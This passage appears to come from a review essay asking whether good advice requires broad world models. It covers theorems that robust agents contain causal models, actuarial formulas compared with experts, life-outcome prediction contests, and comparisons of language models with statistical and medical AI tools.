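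A decision-maker's choices can reveal what information it has. Suppose 4% of the patients on a ward have an infection and the treatment threshold is 0.10. With no other information, a good decision-maker treats nobody. If it is then told that an outbreak has infected a random fraction q of all the patients, each patient's probability of infection becomes q + (1 − q) × 0.04, which reaches 0.10 when q is 0.0625. An observer who doesn't know the original rate can raise q until the decision-maker starts treating people, then work back from 0.0625 to 4%. The decision-maker never stated the rate, but it needed equivalent information to switch at the right point.

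Richens and Everitt apply this method to the whole network. They prove that, for almost all decision problems of the kind they study, the best choices under every such shift determine all the causal relations and probabilities among the variables that influence the outcome. A summary of *Robust agents learn causal world models* on the Alignment Forum, a site for AI safety research, gives the intuition. To control an outcome when anything may change, an agent must know what directly affects it, then what affects those causes, and so on back through the network. If the choices are only close to the best, the observer recovers an approximate model, whose error grows in proportion to the regret when the regret is small. Conversely, an accurate causal model is enough to find good choices under these shifts.

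The theorem covers decisions that do not change the environment. These include simple predictions, so it applies even to a sepsis score, which answers only one question. If the score had to stay accurate without refitting after any change in the patients, their drugs or the laboratory's methods, it would need to contain a causal model of how these are related. Richens and Everitt give the example of a doctor who moves to a ward where every patient has had a treatment that cures some diseases but has side effects. To judge these patients' risks correctly without trial and error, the doctor has to know how the treatment affects the diseases and how the diseases produce symptoms. Richens and Everitt conclude that a medical AI with the same ability would need similar knowledge. *Agents Robust to Distribution Shifts Learn Causal World Models Even Under Mediation* (Ceriscioli and Mohan, 2025) extends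 the result to agents whose actions do change their environment, such as a robot that moves around a factory and transforms products.

The outcome determines how broad the causal model must be. For sepsis, the model would include infections, drugs and laboratory methods. For a safe night at home, it would also include the stairs, the daughter and the pharmacy's opening hours. This supports the breadth premise for open-ended decisions, but only if the adviser must cope with changes to all of these unaided. Richens and Everitt expect a system that is robust to fewer shifts to need a less complete model. A hospital can also refit a narrow tool on recent patients or stop using it after a major change, and neither counts as a failure to decide well under the theorem.

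### Extracting a world model from an agent's choices

*General agents contain world models* (Richens, Abel and colleagues, 2025) keeps the environment fixed and varies the goals. The environment has a finite number of states. The agent can see which state it is in and can eventually get from any state to any other. In each state it chooses among at least two actions, and each action has a fixed probability of leading to each possible next state, called a transition probability. A world model here means an estimate of these transition probabilities.

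A simple goal is to reach some state immediately, at the next step, or eventually. The agent may also have to achieve several goals in order, and the number of goals in the sequence is called the depth, n. Some goals offer alternatives. For example, a maintenance robot might have to either repair a machine through a series of steps or find an engineer and report the fault. To choose well, it must weigh the difficulty of the repair against the chance of finding an engineer.

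The agent can be imperfect, but for every goal up to depth n, its probability of success must be at least 1 − δ times that of the best possible agent. If δ is 0.1 and the best possible agent would succeed 80% of the time, this agent must succeed at least 72% of the time. The theorem assumes nothing about the agent's internal workings or training.

To extract the model, an observer asks the agent to choose between two bets. Suppose a robot pushes a sticky door that opens with probability 0.3, and the observer wants to find this probability. The robot has to push the closed door 10 times, going back to its starting position after each attempt. It can aim for either of two results:

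- the door opens at most r times;
- the door opens more than r times.

The robot's first action commits it to one of them. The observer repeats the question with r = 0, 1, 2 and so on. When r is 2, the chance of more than two openings is about 62%, so a good agent bets on more than two. When r is 3, the chance of at most three openings is about 65%, so the agent switches to betting on at most three. The switch occurs at the median number of openings, 3 out of 10, which gives an estimate of 0.3. With 100 pushes, the observer could estimate the probability more precisely. The same procedure works for every action in every state, so the observer can reconstruct the whole table of transition probabilities from the agent's choices.

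If the true probability is P, the error of the estimate is at most:

*√[ 2P(1 − P) / ((n − 1)(1 − δ)) ]*

For the door, where P is 0.3, the formula gives these limits:

| Greatest goal depth, n | Maximum error if δ = 0.1 | Maximum error if δ = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 0.34 | 0.46 |
| 11 | 0.22 | 0.29 |
| 101 | 0.07 | 0.09 |
| 1,001 | 0.02 | 0.03 |

Making the goals about a hundred times as deep reduces the maximum error to about a tenth of its previous size, and the error falls faster for a nearly perfect agent. Depth matters more than reliability in this table. An agent that succeeds only half as often as the best one still needs an accurate model if its goals are deep enough.

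Rare events are an exception. If an action has a one-in-a-thousand chance of causing some result, an agent with δ = 0.1 and goals up to depth 101 could be wrong about that chance by almost 0.005, nearly five times its true value. The agent can therefore meet the theorem's standard without knowing whether the result is possible, although good medical advice sometimes depends on knowing about a rare side effect.

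Richens and colleagues tested a simplified version of the procedure on agents in a random environment with 20 states and five actions. The agents did well on average but failed completely at some goals, so they did not meet the theorem's standard. The procedure still recovered the transition probabilities with a low average error, which fell as the agents could handle deeper goals. This suggests that the result does not depend on success at every goal, at least in a small environment.

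The result depends on goals with more than one step. Richens and colleagues proved that nobody can recover even rough transition probabilities from an agent that is optimal only for goals it must reach at the next step. Such an agent needs to know which action is most likely to work, but not how likely. A program could therefore always recommend the best of three antibiotics for tonight without containing the probability that any of them will work.

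### Random choices and hidden states

Real agents often choose partly at random and cannot see everything around them. Cifuentes (2026), in *General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity*, extended the theorem to both cases. For agents that choose at random, the proof requires δ below 0.5. An agent that tosses a coin between the two bets succeeds at least half as often as the best agent, whatever the probabilities are, so at δ = 0.5 its choices may reveal nothing about those probabilities.

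Cifuentes also showed that much simpler goals are enough if the agent's choices are not random. Each goal offers only two alternatives, such as the door opening on its first two pushes or staying shut on its first five. If the robot is optimal and chooses the first, then P² is at least (1 − P)⁵, which narrows the range of possible values for P. By varying the numbers of pushes, an observer can estimate P with an error that falls roughly in proportion to 1/n, apart from a logarithmic factor.

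The extension to hidden states holds even if every state looks the same to the agent. This is because the goals refer to the true states, and an agent can reach a true state without knowing it. In Cifuentes's proof, the agent makes one informed choice between the two bets and then moves at random until the necessary events have occurred. This works only because the agent has unlimited time, and Cifuentes notes that a penalty for delay might make the result false.

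Cifuentes adds that the result can fail if the goals refer to what the agent observes. If everything looks the same to the agent, it can satisfy all such goals and know nothing about the world behind its observations. This matters for advisers, because people often judge advice by what they can see. An adviser judged by whether patients report feeling better might need a good model of those reports and a much poorer one of the patients' diseases.

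### Does an adviser meet the conditions?

These theorems can apply to an adviser that has no power to act. The 2025 theorem covers any rule that takes a history and a goal and returns the next action. The adviser's answers form such a rule if a person asks what to do at every step and always follows the answer. But if the person rejects bad suggestions and supplies missing facts, the success is due to both of them. The theorem then implies only that their combined behaviour contains a model, much of which may come from the person. This agrees with the weaker conclusion from MYCIN, that the person and the tool together need the knowledge.

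"General" in the title means success at many goals within one environment, not broad knowledge. The agents in the 20-state test were fairly general in this sense, although they had learned about nothing outside that environment. A program that could plan any sequence of deliveries inside a hospital would need an accurate model of the corridors and lifts, but no model of the patients. Zhu (2026) notes in a survey of the field, *An Introduction to World Models for Generalist Agents*, that researchers use "world model" loosely and that such a model need not capture every aspect of an environment. So a tool can contain a world model in the theorem's sense and still have narrow knowledge.

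Advice about someone's life is harder to limit to a narrow environment, because it involves their home, family and work, and people have different goals. One patient wants to be at a wedding on Saturday, while another is afraid to be alone. An adviser that reliably planned for all of them would come close to the theorem's idea of a general agent. The adviser's job requires this breadth, but the theorem doesn't establish how much of the job a machine has to do.

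Medicine also breaks some of the theorem's assumptions. The proof assumes the agent can return to any state and try again, but a patient who dies cannot return to an earlier state. It also assumes fixed probabilities, but a drug's chance of working changes as bacteria become resistant to antibiotics. The theorem therefore doesn't strictly apply to a medical adviser. The underlying idea, that succeeding reliably at long and varied plans requires knowing what actions lead to, could still be true in medicine, but it would need other evidence.

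Even where the assumptions hold, the theorem requires little knowledge of the world for short plans. Going home tonight might involve five steps: getting up the stairs, collecting the tablets, taking them, checking for fever and coming back if it returns. At depth 5 with δ = 0.1, the table allows an error of 0.34 for an event whose probability is 0.3, so the theorem guarantees almost nothing about what the adviser knows. The adviser may well know much more, but succeeding at such plans does not prove that it does.

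The 2025 theorem applies more strongly to an adviser that guides someone through years of diabetes, with hundreds of linked decisions and aims that change as the person ages. Safety researchers also have other reasons to worry about machines planning over long horizons. A doctor could avoid giving a machine that task by consulting a separate risk score at each visit and planning the overall treatment themselves. Each score would inform only one decision, so the theorem would not imply that any of them must contain a model of how one decision affects the next.

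## Statistical models on structured data: the strongest results for narrow tools

A doctor who plans the treatment and consults a risk score at each visit benefits only if the score is at least as accurate as the doctor's own estimate. Researchers have compared formulas with experts on such predictions for almost a century, and the experts have rarely been more accurate.

### Formulas against experts

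*The Actuary's Final Word on Algorithmic Decision Making* (Recht, 2025) describes how the sociologist Ernest Burgess tried in the 1920s to predict which prisoners in Illinois would offend again after release on parole. Burgess listed 21 factors, such as age, type of offence and whether the man had held a job, and gave each man one point for every favourable factor. Only one of the 68 men with at least 16 points offended again, compared with 19 of the 25 men with fewer than five.

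Burgess also compared the score with the opinions of two prison psychiatrists. When the score predicted that a man would keep to his parole, it was right 86% of the time, against 85% and 80% for the psychiatrists. When it predicted a violation, it was right 51% of the time, against 30% and 51%. The psychiatrists could call a case uncertain, while the score made a prediction for everyone.

In *Clinical Versus Statistical Prediction*, the psychologist Paul Meehl reviewed the roughly 20 comparisons of this kind that existed by 1954. The formula did at least as well as the expert in all of them. Later researchers pooled many more comparisons, and Recht gives the results of two of these meta-analyses.

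| Meta-analysis | Predictions compared | Formula better | About equal | Expert better |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grove and colleagues (2000) | 136 | 46% | 48% | Under 6% |
| Ægisdóttir and colleagues (2006) | 48 | 52% | 38% | 10% |

Grove and colleagues counted one side as better only if it was ahead by about five percentage points or more, so nearly half of their comparisons were ties. Even a tie counts against the claim that good advice needs broad models, because the experts knew far more about people than a sum of points includes, and in those comparisons their knowledge made no measurable difference.

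Recht explains this with some simple decision theory. Suppose 100 prisoners have identical records and 30 of them will offend again. Nothing in the records separates the 30 from the 70, so the best prediction depends only on the rate in the group. One common measure of error, the Brier score, is the squared difference between the predicted probability and what happened (1 or 0), averaged over all cases. If a fraction q of the group offends and everyone receives the prediction p, the score is:

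*q(1 − p)² + (1 − q)p²*

The expected squared error is lowest when the predicted probability equals the true rate. If the true rate among 100 men is 0.3, predicting 0.3 for all of them gives an error of 0.21. A judge who predicts 0.1 for half of them and 0.5 for the other half, based on uninformative impressions, has the right average but an error of 0.25. A formula built from past counts comes close to the lowest possible error as long as the future resembles the past.

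Recht calls this a rigged game, because judging predictions by their average already determines which method is best. Meehl also required that the question have a short list of possible answers and that the expert and the formula have the same machine-readable data. He thought clinical expertise was indispensable for open-ended questions. His result therefore doesn't contradict the view that open-ended advice needs broad knowledge, but it shows that many questions about people's lives are less open-ended than the experts who answer them believe.

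### A rule with equal weights

Even a crude formula can be useful. Robyn Dawes (1979), in *The Robust Beauty of Improper Linear Models in Decision Making*, studied rules that add up a few measurements without working out how much each should count. Dawes gave the example of two applicants to graduate school, one with a better entrance exam score and the other with better grades. Serious applicants have exam scores between 500 and 800 and grade averages between 3.0 and 4.0, so an easy way to put the two measures on a common scale is to record how far up its range each number lies.

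| | Applicant A | Applicant B |
|---|---|---|
| Exam score | 750 | 680 |
| Position in the range 500–800 | 0.83 | 0.60 |
| Grade average | 3.3 | 3.7 |
| Position in the range 3.0–4.0 | 0.30 | 0.70 |
| Sum | 1.13 | 1.30 |

The rule ranks B above A. If the exam counted double, A would score higher, 1.97 to 1.90, so the weights can decide a close case. Over many applicants the weights matter much less, because a person who is high on both measures ranks high whatever the weights are.

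Dawes compared three ways of predicting how professors would later rate 111 psychology students at the University of Oregon. The admissions committee's own ratings had a correlation of 0.19 with the later ones, where 0 means no relation and 1 a perfect one. A formula with fitted weights for exam score, grades and the selectivity of the student's college reached 0.38, and weighting the same three variables equally reached 0.48. The committee's figure is unreliable because only 23 of the students had comparable ratings. Fitted weights can do worse than equal ones because they also fit chance patterns in a small sample. Dawes recommended having 15 or 20 past cases for each variable before relying on fitted weights.

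Dawes also discusses a study of Hodgkin's disease in which doctors examined biopsies from 193 patients, recorded a set of features and then rated how severe each case was overall. Their overall ratings had practically no relation to how long the patients lived, but a formula that combined the recorded features did predict survival. Dawes concluded that people are good at knowing what to look for but bad at combining what they find. The formula worked without any knowledge of pathology because pathologists had already chosen and read its inputs.

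### The broken leg

Meehl also gave the best-known example of a formula going wrong. A table of past behaviour shows that Professor Glotz goes to the cinema on 90% of Fridays, but this week he has broken his leg. Anyone who knows this will put the chance of his going near zero, while the table still gives 90% because nobody thought to include a column for broken legs. This is McCarthy's qualification problem in statistical form, since a table with that column would still omit other obstacles, such as a snowstorm or a power cut.

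Meehl's test for whether people should correct the formula using information it leaves out was to count how often such corrections turn out to be right. With yes-or-no forecasts, overriding the formula helps only if more than half of the overrides are correct. Suppose a forecast that Glotz will always go is right on 90 of 100 Fridays. A friend overrides it on 20 Fridays, and Glotz stays at home on six of them. The friend has corrected six errors and made 14 new ones, so the forecasts are now right only 82 times. If the friend had overridden only those six, they would have been right 96 times.

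A broken leg passes this test easily, because the friend can check it and it nearly settles the outcome, but a feeling that this Friday is different may not. *Discretion in Hiring* (Hoffman, Kahn and Li, 2018) studied 15 firms that tested job applicants but let managers overrule the test. The managers who overruled it more often hired people who left sooner. *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop* (De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova, 2020) found better judgment among call workers at an American child welfare agency. A software fault had made the agency's risk tool display some wrong scores, and the workers followed these less often than the correct ones. The workers also had other information about each family, which may be why they were better than the managers at judging when to doubt the tool.

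This gives some support to leaving broad knowledge to the person. The approach works when the person overrides the tool rarely and on the basis of a definite fact. Hospitals and agencies can check whether this is happening by recording overrides.

### Predicting how lives turn out

*Measuring the predictability of life outcomes with a scientific mass collaboration* (Salganik, Lundberg and colleagues, 2020) describes the Fragile Families Challenge, which tested whether a much richer description of people's lives allows far better predictions than formulas with a few variables. The data came from a study that had followed children born in large American cities around 2000. Participating researchers received 12,942 variables on 4,242 families, collected between the child's birth and age nine. They had to predict six outcomes at age 15, including the child's school grades, whether the family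 had been evicted and whether the main carer had lost a job. They saw these outcomes for half of the families and had to predict many of the rest.

The organisers scored valid entries from 160 teams by R², which is 1 for perfect predictions and 0 for predicting the average for everyone. The best entries reached about 0.2 for grades and for material hardship, and about 0.05 for the other four outcomes. An R² of 0.2 means the typical error is only about a tenth smaller than it would be from predicting the average. A simple model with four variables, three about the mother and one measuring the outcome or something close to it at age nine, did only slightly worse than the winners and beat many entries. Although the teams used very different methods, their predictions were closer to one another than to the actual outcomes.

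The six outcomes might have been unusually hard to predict, so *Machine Learning Models Trained on a Longitudinal Survey Dataset* (Cantrell, Anchuri and colleagues, 2026) extended the test to 484 outcomes from the same study, with up to 15,160 models trained for each. The median R² was 0.03, and for 31% of the outcomes the chosen model did no better than predicting the average. The median gain in R² over a model that used only one variable was 0.01. The gain for height at 15 was about 0.3, but adding the child's height percentile at nine to the one-variable model removed nearly all of it.

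Larger datasets and language models have not changed these findings much. *Births are difficult to predict* (Sivak, Cantrell and colleagues, 2026) reports on a contest to predict which Dutch residents would have a child within three years. One part used government registers, with training data on about four million people. The organisers scored entries by F1, which combines the share of actual parents that a model finds with the share of its positive predictions that are correct. The best entry, an ensemble of decision trees, an established method for tabular data, scored 0.59. A language model trained on life histories written as text scored 0.57.

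In the other part, teams had survey answers from only about a thousand people, and the best F1 score was 0.76. Births were more common in that group, which makes a high F1 easier to reach, but the survey model also had smaller errors when Sivak and colleagues tested both models on the same people. The survey had asked people whether they intended to have a child, and a model that used only this answer scored 0.64. The four million life histories in the first part did not include this answer, and the larger amount of data did not make up for its absence.

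Researchers disagree about how much better any model could do. *The origins of unpredictability in life outcome prediction tasks* (2024) argues that we should expect poor predictions of many life outcomes even with complex algorithms and large datasets. *On the Unknowable Limits to Prediction* (2024) objects that researchers call error irreducible when better data and methods are reducing it. Sivak and colleagues estimated the limit for births by simulating chance in conception, pregnancy and contraception. Because of chance, even a model given all the other information in the simulation would score between 0.86 and 0.94 on the survey data, which still leaves room to improve on the best entry.

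The limits on prediction in these results also apply to general advisers. A system with a rich model of human life still could not predict which carer will lose a job in six years if that depends on a factory that has yet to close. It could give better advice than a narrow tool by suggesting a plan that works whether or not the carer keeps the job. But that advantage would come from handling uncertainty well, since nobody has shown that a broader model makes such outcomes much more predictable.

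### Language models and statistical models on the same records

Most comparisons on hospital records use AUROC (the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve), which is the probability that a model scores a randomly chosen patient who has the outcome higher than a randomly chosen patient who doesn't. Guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect ranking gives 1. Readmission to hospital is hard to predict by this measure. *Machine Learning Prediction of 90-Day Readmission and Mortality in General Internal Medicine* reports an AUROC of about 0.82 for death but only 0.645 for readmission, and notes that reviews find 0.60 to 0.70 for readmission whatever the algorithm. It attributes the low readmission figures largely to factors missing from the records, which may well include whether a relative can help at home. A meta-analysis cited in *Prediction of 30-Day All-Cause Hospital Readmissions*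 found that machine learning improved AUROC by an average of 0.03 over older methods.

AUROC has two weaknesses that matter for advice. First, it depends only on the order of the scores. If a model halved all its probabilities, its AUROC would stay the same, but a patient with a true risk of 0.15 would get 0.075 and fall below a treatment threshold of 0.10. Second, AUROC can be high even when most alarms are false. Suppose 30 of 1,000 patients will die, and a model flags 24 of them along with a tenth of the survivors. The ranking is respectable, but only 24 of the 121 flagged patients, or 20%, will die. *GLoC-EHR* (2026) therefore recommends AUPRC (the area under the precision-recall curve) for rare outcomes, since it falls when many of the flagged patients do not have the outcome.

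Language models that haven't been trained on the records do poorly on these tasks. *REACT-LLM* (2025) compared 15 of them with traditional models on seven clinical predictions. A language model came out ahead only once, when Gemini 2 Flash had an AUPRC of 0.854 against 0.847 on one task. *TRIAGE* (2026) tested GPT-5.1 on patients' measurements over time and found that its AUPRC was 7 points below a specialised network's on one dataset and 47 points below on another. *Prompt-Sensitive Decision Behavior of Large Language Models* found that the models' answers about deaths from brain haemorrhage in intensive care also changed substantially with the wording of the prompt.

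Newer models have narrowed the gap but not closed it. *VRLLM* (2026) describes a November 2026 test in which each model scored 10,000 transactions from 1 to 1,000. GPT-6 Astra did much better than earlier models, but when the test limited false alarms to the rate that practical use allows, neither it nor Claude Fable 5.1 caught any of the target cases. This was partly because many transactions had tied scores, as Astra used only 266 different scores and Fable used 114.

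The calculation with the 100 prisoners suggests a reason. The best score depends on how often the outcome occurred among similar cases in the same hospital or bank. A language model trained on medical textbooks may be able to explain why a high lactate level is a bad sign, but the textbooks don't record what happened to last year's patients on a particular ward. *Large Language Models are Approximate Survival Estimators* (2026) fits this explanation. Given descriptions of cancer patients, the language models estimated survival times realistically, but they ranked individual patients less accurately than a statistical model fitted to past cases. Language models are most useful where nobody has enough cases to fit a statistical model.

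When researchers train a language model on the records, most of its disadvantage disappears. The trained system in *TRIAGE* reached a mean AUROC of 87.3 out of 100, against 87.0 for the best specialised model, and could also give its reasons in words. This suggests that the narrow tools' advantage came from training on the relevant cases rather than from being narrow. But the general model gained very little accuracy from its broader knowledge, so a hospital that wants only a prediction has no strong reason to switch.

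The advantage shifts to language models when the facts are in free text. *ClinicRealm* found that modern language models predict well from clinical notes. *Count-Based Approaches Remain Strong* (2025) reports that a group of language-model agents won some tasks on structured records, but models that simply count diagnoses and treatments remained hard to beat.

The two kinds of system can also work together. In *Language Models as Interfaces, Not Oracles* (2026), a language model extracts facts about a child with suspected appendicitis, and a set of decision trees turns them into a risk score. On patients from a different site, this combination was right 80.7% of the time, compared with 70.8% for GPT-5.5 alone and 70.4% for Claude Opus 4.7 alone. GPT-5.5 alone missed 78 of the 230 children who had appendicitis. In the combined system, the language model reads a messy case and records its features,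 which Dawes thought people were good at, but people still decided which features to record.

### General in one kind of data

Some newer systems are general in a more limited way. Developers train a foundation model on broad data and then use it for many tasks. TabPFN, a foundation model for tables, learned from millions of artificial tables and can make predictions for a new one without separate training. Chronos-2 does the same for time series, which are measurements repeated over time. *LLM Evaluation is a Forecasting Problem* (Thomas, Block and Goldblum, 2026) used Chronos-2 to forecast how accurate language models would be on future test questions. Chronos-2 gave better monthly forecasts than assuming that last month's score would continue, but so did simple smoothing methods from the 1950s.

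Chronos-2 can process temperatures, sales or test scores without needing information about which of these the numbers represent. Its task is therefore broad, but it contains hardly any knowledge of the world.

Breadth of this kind sometimes helps a great deal with hospital records. *One Loss to Rule Them All* (2026) compares models that first learned from many patients' whole histories with XGBoost, a standard decision-tree method. The best of them predicted death with an AUROC of 0.963, against 0.875 for XGBoost, but none beat XGBoost on stroke. *Scaling Recurrence-aware Foundation Models for Clinical Records via Next-Visit Prediction* (2026) compares RAVEN, a model trained to predict patients' next visits, with MedGemma-27B, a medical language model. Without further training for the task, RAVEN scored higher at predicting all six diseases over two years, with 0.789 against 0.620 for dementia,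 though the estimates for pancreatic cancer were too uncertain to separate the two models. A smaller model that had been trained for each disease beat RAVEN on four of the six.

### Weather forecasts

Machine-learned weather models are the clearest success for narrow knowledge. GraphCast, which Google DeepMind published in 2023, takes in current temperature, wind, pressure and humidity, along with their values from six hours ago, at about a million points around the globe and at many heights above them. It then predicts the same quantities six hours ahead. By feeding its predictions back in, it produces a ten-day forecast in about a minute. It learned from roughly four decades of reconstructed weather, and on most measures it was more accurate than the leading physics-based model of the time.

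Weather services soon adopted the method. In February 2025, the European Centre for Medium-Range Weather Forecasts began running its own learned model alongside its physics-based one and reported gains of up to 20% on some measures. In that year's Atlantic hurricane season, a Google DeepMind model predicted storm tracks much more accurately than the main American physics-based model. Early learned models were weaker at predicting storm intensity, partly because the reconstructed weather data they were trained on smooths out the strongest winds.

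GraphCast contains a world model by any reasonable definition, since it predicts how the atmosphere will change. But it does not model people, and a hurricane takes the same path regardless of the forecast, so Yudkowsky's worry about users' reactions does not apply.

An official deciding whether to evacuate a city needs more than a storm forecast. Whether a 20% chance of a hit justifies evacuation depends on how long the roads take to clear, which hospitals can move their patients, and how many people will ignore the next warning if this one proves false. The official can also wait six hours for a better forecast. Like the diagnostic test in Pauker and Kassirer's rule, waiting provides more information before the decision, but it uses up six hours of daylight on the roads. A better track forecast improves this decision even if the weather model includes nothing about hospitals, provided that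 someone else knows about them.

### What the successes have in common

All these tools predict an outcome that someone defined in advance and that people can later check. Such an outcome can be hard to find. Dawes wanted to admit students who would flourish in their profession, but nobody could measure that until 20 years after they graduated, if at all, so he used the professors' ratings instead.

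The tools also need many past cases. Weather forecasters have data from thousands of days, and Burgess had a thousand parole cases. A government considering a new kind of treaty has perhaps two or three precedents, so forecasting such one-off events needs a different approach. More cases help only up to a point. In the Dutch contest, the gains became marginal after about 100,000 people.

These models need conditions to stay much the same. The laws of physics don't change, which is one reason the models work so well for weather. Hospitals and populations do change, and Recht notes that medical risk scores may remain in use for decades although they lose accuracy within years. Technology companies avoid this by constantly retraining their systems. Language models have the same problem. Thomas and colleagues found that they make better predictions about text from years close to their training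 data, and that accuracy falls more for later text than for earlier text.

Finally, a narrow tool answers a question that somebody else has chosen. A hospital that wants to know whether a patient can safely go home might use a readmission score, because readmissions are easy to count. But a patient who dies at home is never readmitted, so the death could count as a success. *When Do LLMs Model the Right Target?* (2026) tested whether language models avoid this kind of mistake when asked to build a risk model. With no hint, the Sol version of GPT-5 chose a suitable outcome to predict in 29 of 30 attempts, while none of the other five models did so more than four times. With some context, two of the others reached 28. Given a full specification, every model succeeded at least 29 times. Whoever writes that specification needs to know that patients sometimes die at home, even though the finished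 score can be calculated without that knowledge.

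## General and specialised language models tested on expert questions

Doctors also ask questions that no table of past cases can answer. *First, do NOHARM* (Wu, Nateghi Haredasht et al., 2025) gives the example of a 68-year-old woman with advanced melanoma who had a severe reaction five days after a dose of the cancer drug nivolumab. She wants to continue treatment, and the question is whether she should have the next dose, due in two weeks. A language model can accept such a question as input, unlike a risk score. Researchers have tested many models on questions like this, often comparing general models with medical ones.

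The medical systems are less specialised than they sound. Google made MedGemma by giving its general Gemma 3 models extra medical training. OpenEvidence, which many American doctors use, relies on retrieval, in which a program searches medical articles and guidelines and a language model writes an answer based on the results. Other products, such as the diagnostic product *Doctorina*, consist mainly of a scaffold, a program around a language model that gives it tools, search, memory or a fixed sequence of steps. *Performance of Clinical AI System and Physicians and Frontier Language Models* (2026) reports that Doctorina used OpenAI's o3 in the role of the doctor, GPT-5 to write the final recommendations, and smaller OpenAI models for translation and references.

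Most of these tests therefore compare two systems that both learned from very broad data. They can show whether narrowing a broad model's sources or training makes its advice better or worse, but not how well a system with only medical knowledge would do.

Early results favoured general models. In 2023, Bloomberg introduced BloombergGPT, a language model trained on text that was about half financial documents. Within months, researchers found that GPT-4, which had no special financial training, did better on most of the financial tasks they compared. In medicine, Google's Med-PaLM 2, a general model with extra medical training, scored 86.5% on MedQA, a set of questions in the style of the American medical licensing exam (*No-Harm-Jury*, 2026). Later in 2023, Microsoft researchers got about 90% from GPT-4 using elaborate prompts and no extra medical training. Neither comparison isolated the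 effect of specialising, because the models also differed in size and in how they were built.

### The NYU study and its critics

In June 2026, *Nature Medicine* published a comparison by Eric Oermann and colleagues at NYU Langone Health, a hospital system in New York. They tested two medical products, OpenEvidence and UpToDate Expert AI, against three general models. The first test used 500 MedQA questions. The second used 500 items from HealthBench, a set of health conversations with marking criteria written by physicians. TechTarget's *General-purpose AI beats out specialized clinical AI in some assessments* gives the scores.

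| System | MedQA, % correct | HealthBench, out of 100 |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 97.4 | 79.3 |
| GPT-5.2 | 94.2 | 88.0 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 90.2 | 77.0 |
| OpenEvidence | 89.6 | 62.6 |
| UpToDate Expert AI | 88.4 | 61.3 |

On MedQA, Claude beat OpenEvidence by only three questions out of 500. The gap on HealthBench is much larger, but a panel of three AI models graded the answers. OpenAI created HealthBench, and both sets of questions may have been in the general models' training data, as EMARKETER's *GPT, Gemini, and Claude surpass medical AI tools in physician tests* points out.

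The journal's reviewers also raised the problem of contamination. According to *Generalist Versus Specialist* (Spichak, 2026), the NYU team responded by adding 100 questions based on real queries from physicians. Three physicians from a group of 12 rated each answer for correctness, clarity, completeness and safety, without knowing which system had written it. The general models again scored higher, both on average and on most individual questions. The two medical products did about as well as the AI summary at the top of a Google search.

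Memorised exam answers can't easily explain this result, but the models' writing style might. Marzyeh Ghassemi, a researcher at MIT, told Spichak that general models get higher overall ratings because they are more fluent and conversational. Even so, Ghassemi considered the physicians' ratings the most convincing part of the study, as did Adam Rodman, a physician who studies medical AI.

Both companies objected. UpToDate said that the sample was small, that nobody could reproduce it, and that the test lacked a rigorous clinical standard for correct answers. OpenEvidence demanded a retraction and alleged a conflict of interest. It said the researchers had asked for access to its system to power a competing product, and that the paper appeared after the company refused. Oermann stood by the results and said the team had disclosed its interests as the journal required. The allegation doesn't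 show that any score is wrong. UpToDate's objection about reproducibility matters more, because the team released only sample questions, so outsiders cannot repeat the test.

### A preprint with the opposite result

Later that month, *Expert Evaluation of Clinical AI Tools on Real Point-of-Care Clinical Queries* (Feng, Patel and colleagues, 2026) found OpenEvidence ahead of three general models, GPT-5.5, Gemini 3.1 Pro and Claude Opus 4.8. In the study, 149 physicians compared pairs of answers to 620 questions that doctors had sent to OpenEvidence during one week in June. The physicians judged questions in their own specialties and didn't know which system had written each answer.

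The main measure was the win difference, the percentage of comparisons a system wins minus the percentage it loses. For example, physicians rated OpenEvidence more accurate than GPT-5.5 in 45.0% of comparisons, less accurate in 14.7% and equally accurate in the rest, which is a win difference of about 30 points. In the main analysis of accuracy, OpenEvidence's average win difference against all its rivals was 24.7 points. Claude and Gemini were both close to zero, and GPT-5.5 was at −21.1.

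OpenEvidence supplied the study's questions, emailed the survey to 12,000 physicians and paid those who took part. Only 1.2% of the 12,000 completed it, and about half of those who did had OpenEvidence accounts. However, none of the authors worked for the company, and the statistician analysed the results without knowing which system was which. Among physicians without an account, OpenEvidence still led on accuracy by 22.6 points.

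The two studies' results differ even on HealthBench questions. OpenEvidence trailed every general model by at least 14 points when AI models marked the NYU answers, but it had a win difference of 14 points when Feng and colleagues asked specialists to compare answers. The difference in marking probably contributed, though the samples and some of the models also differed. When Feng and colleagues had AI models repeat the physicians' comparisons, the models generally agreed about the best system but ranked the others differently, and GPT-5.5 strongly favoured its own answers. Physicians have biases too. They tended to rate longer answers as more accurate, and GPT-5.5 gave the shorter answer in 83% of its comparisons.

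How researchers accessed the products may also have affected the scores. Wu and colleagues found that medical products did worse when people typed in the questions than when software sent them directly, although they ran the two kinds of test at different times. Feng and colleagues had a direct connection to OpenEvidence. The company says it refused the NYU team one. If so, the team may have tested a weaker version of the product.

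The NYU team took its physician queries from a hospital version of ChatGPT, while the preprint's questions came from OpenEvidence, and doctors may bring different problems to each. Rodman uses OpenEvidence to look up a drug dose but asks a general model for a second opinion on a tricky case. Many of the sample questions in the preprint are short and self-contained, such as what size separates a lung nodule from a mass. A doctor who asks a question like this has already decided which fact matters, so restricting the sources does little harm and may make the answer easier to trust. That would fit the view that breadth matters more as questions become more open-ended. To test this view properly, researchers would have to give both kinds of system the same questions, sorted by how open-ended they are.

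### Adding medical training to a general model

*LiveMedBench* (Yan, Ji and colleagues, 2026) reduces the risk of contamination by collecting new cases every week from online forums where verified physicians give advice. It has 2,756 cases in English and Chinese. A program turns each physician's advice into criteria, with positive weights for things the answer should include and negative weights for mistakes. A model's score is the total weight of the criteria its answer meets, divided by the total positive weight. Suppose the answer should include three points worth 10, 6 and 4, and loses 5 if it recommends antibiotics for a virus. An answer that includes the first two points but also recommends antibiotics scores (10 + 6 − 5) / 20, or 0.55.

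GPT-5.2 came first among 38 models with 39.2%. Models lose points for leaving out things the forum physician mentioned, so this score does not mean that 61% of GPT-5.2's advice was wrong. The automatic scores correlated at only 0.54 with physicians' scores on a sample of 50 cases, so small differences between models may mean little.

Yan and colleagues' results are more mixed than their conclusion that general models consistently beat medical ones. The Chinese medical model Baichuan M3 scored 25.6%, ahead of the general models GLM-4.5 (22.5%), Gemini 3 Pro (18.3%) and Claude 3.7 Sonnet (17.0%). MedGemma 27B, a much smaller medical model, scored 5.9%.

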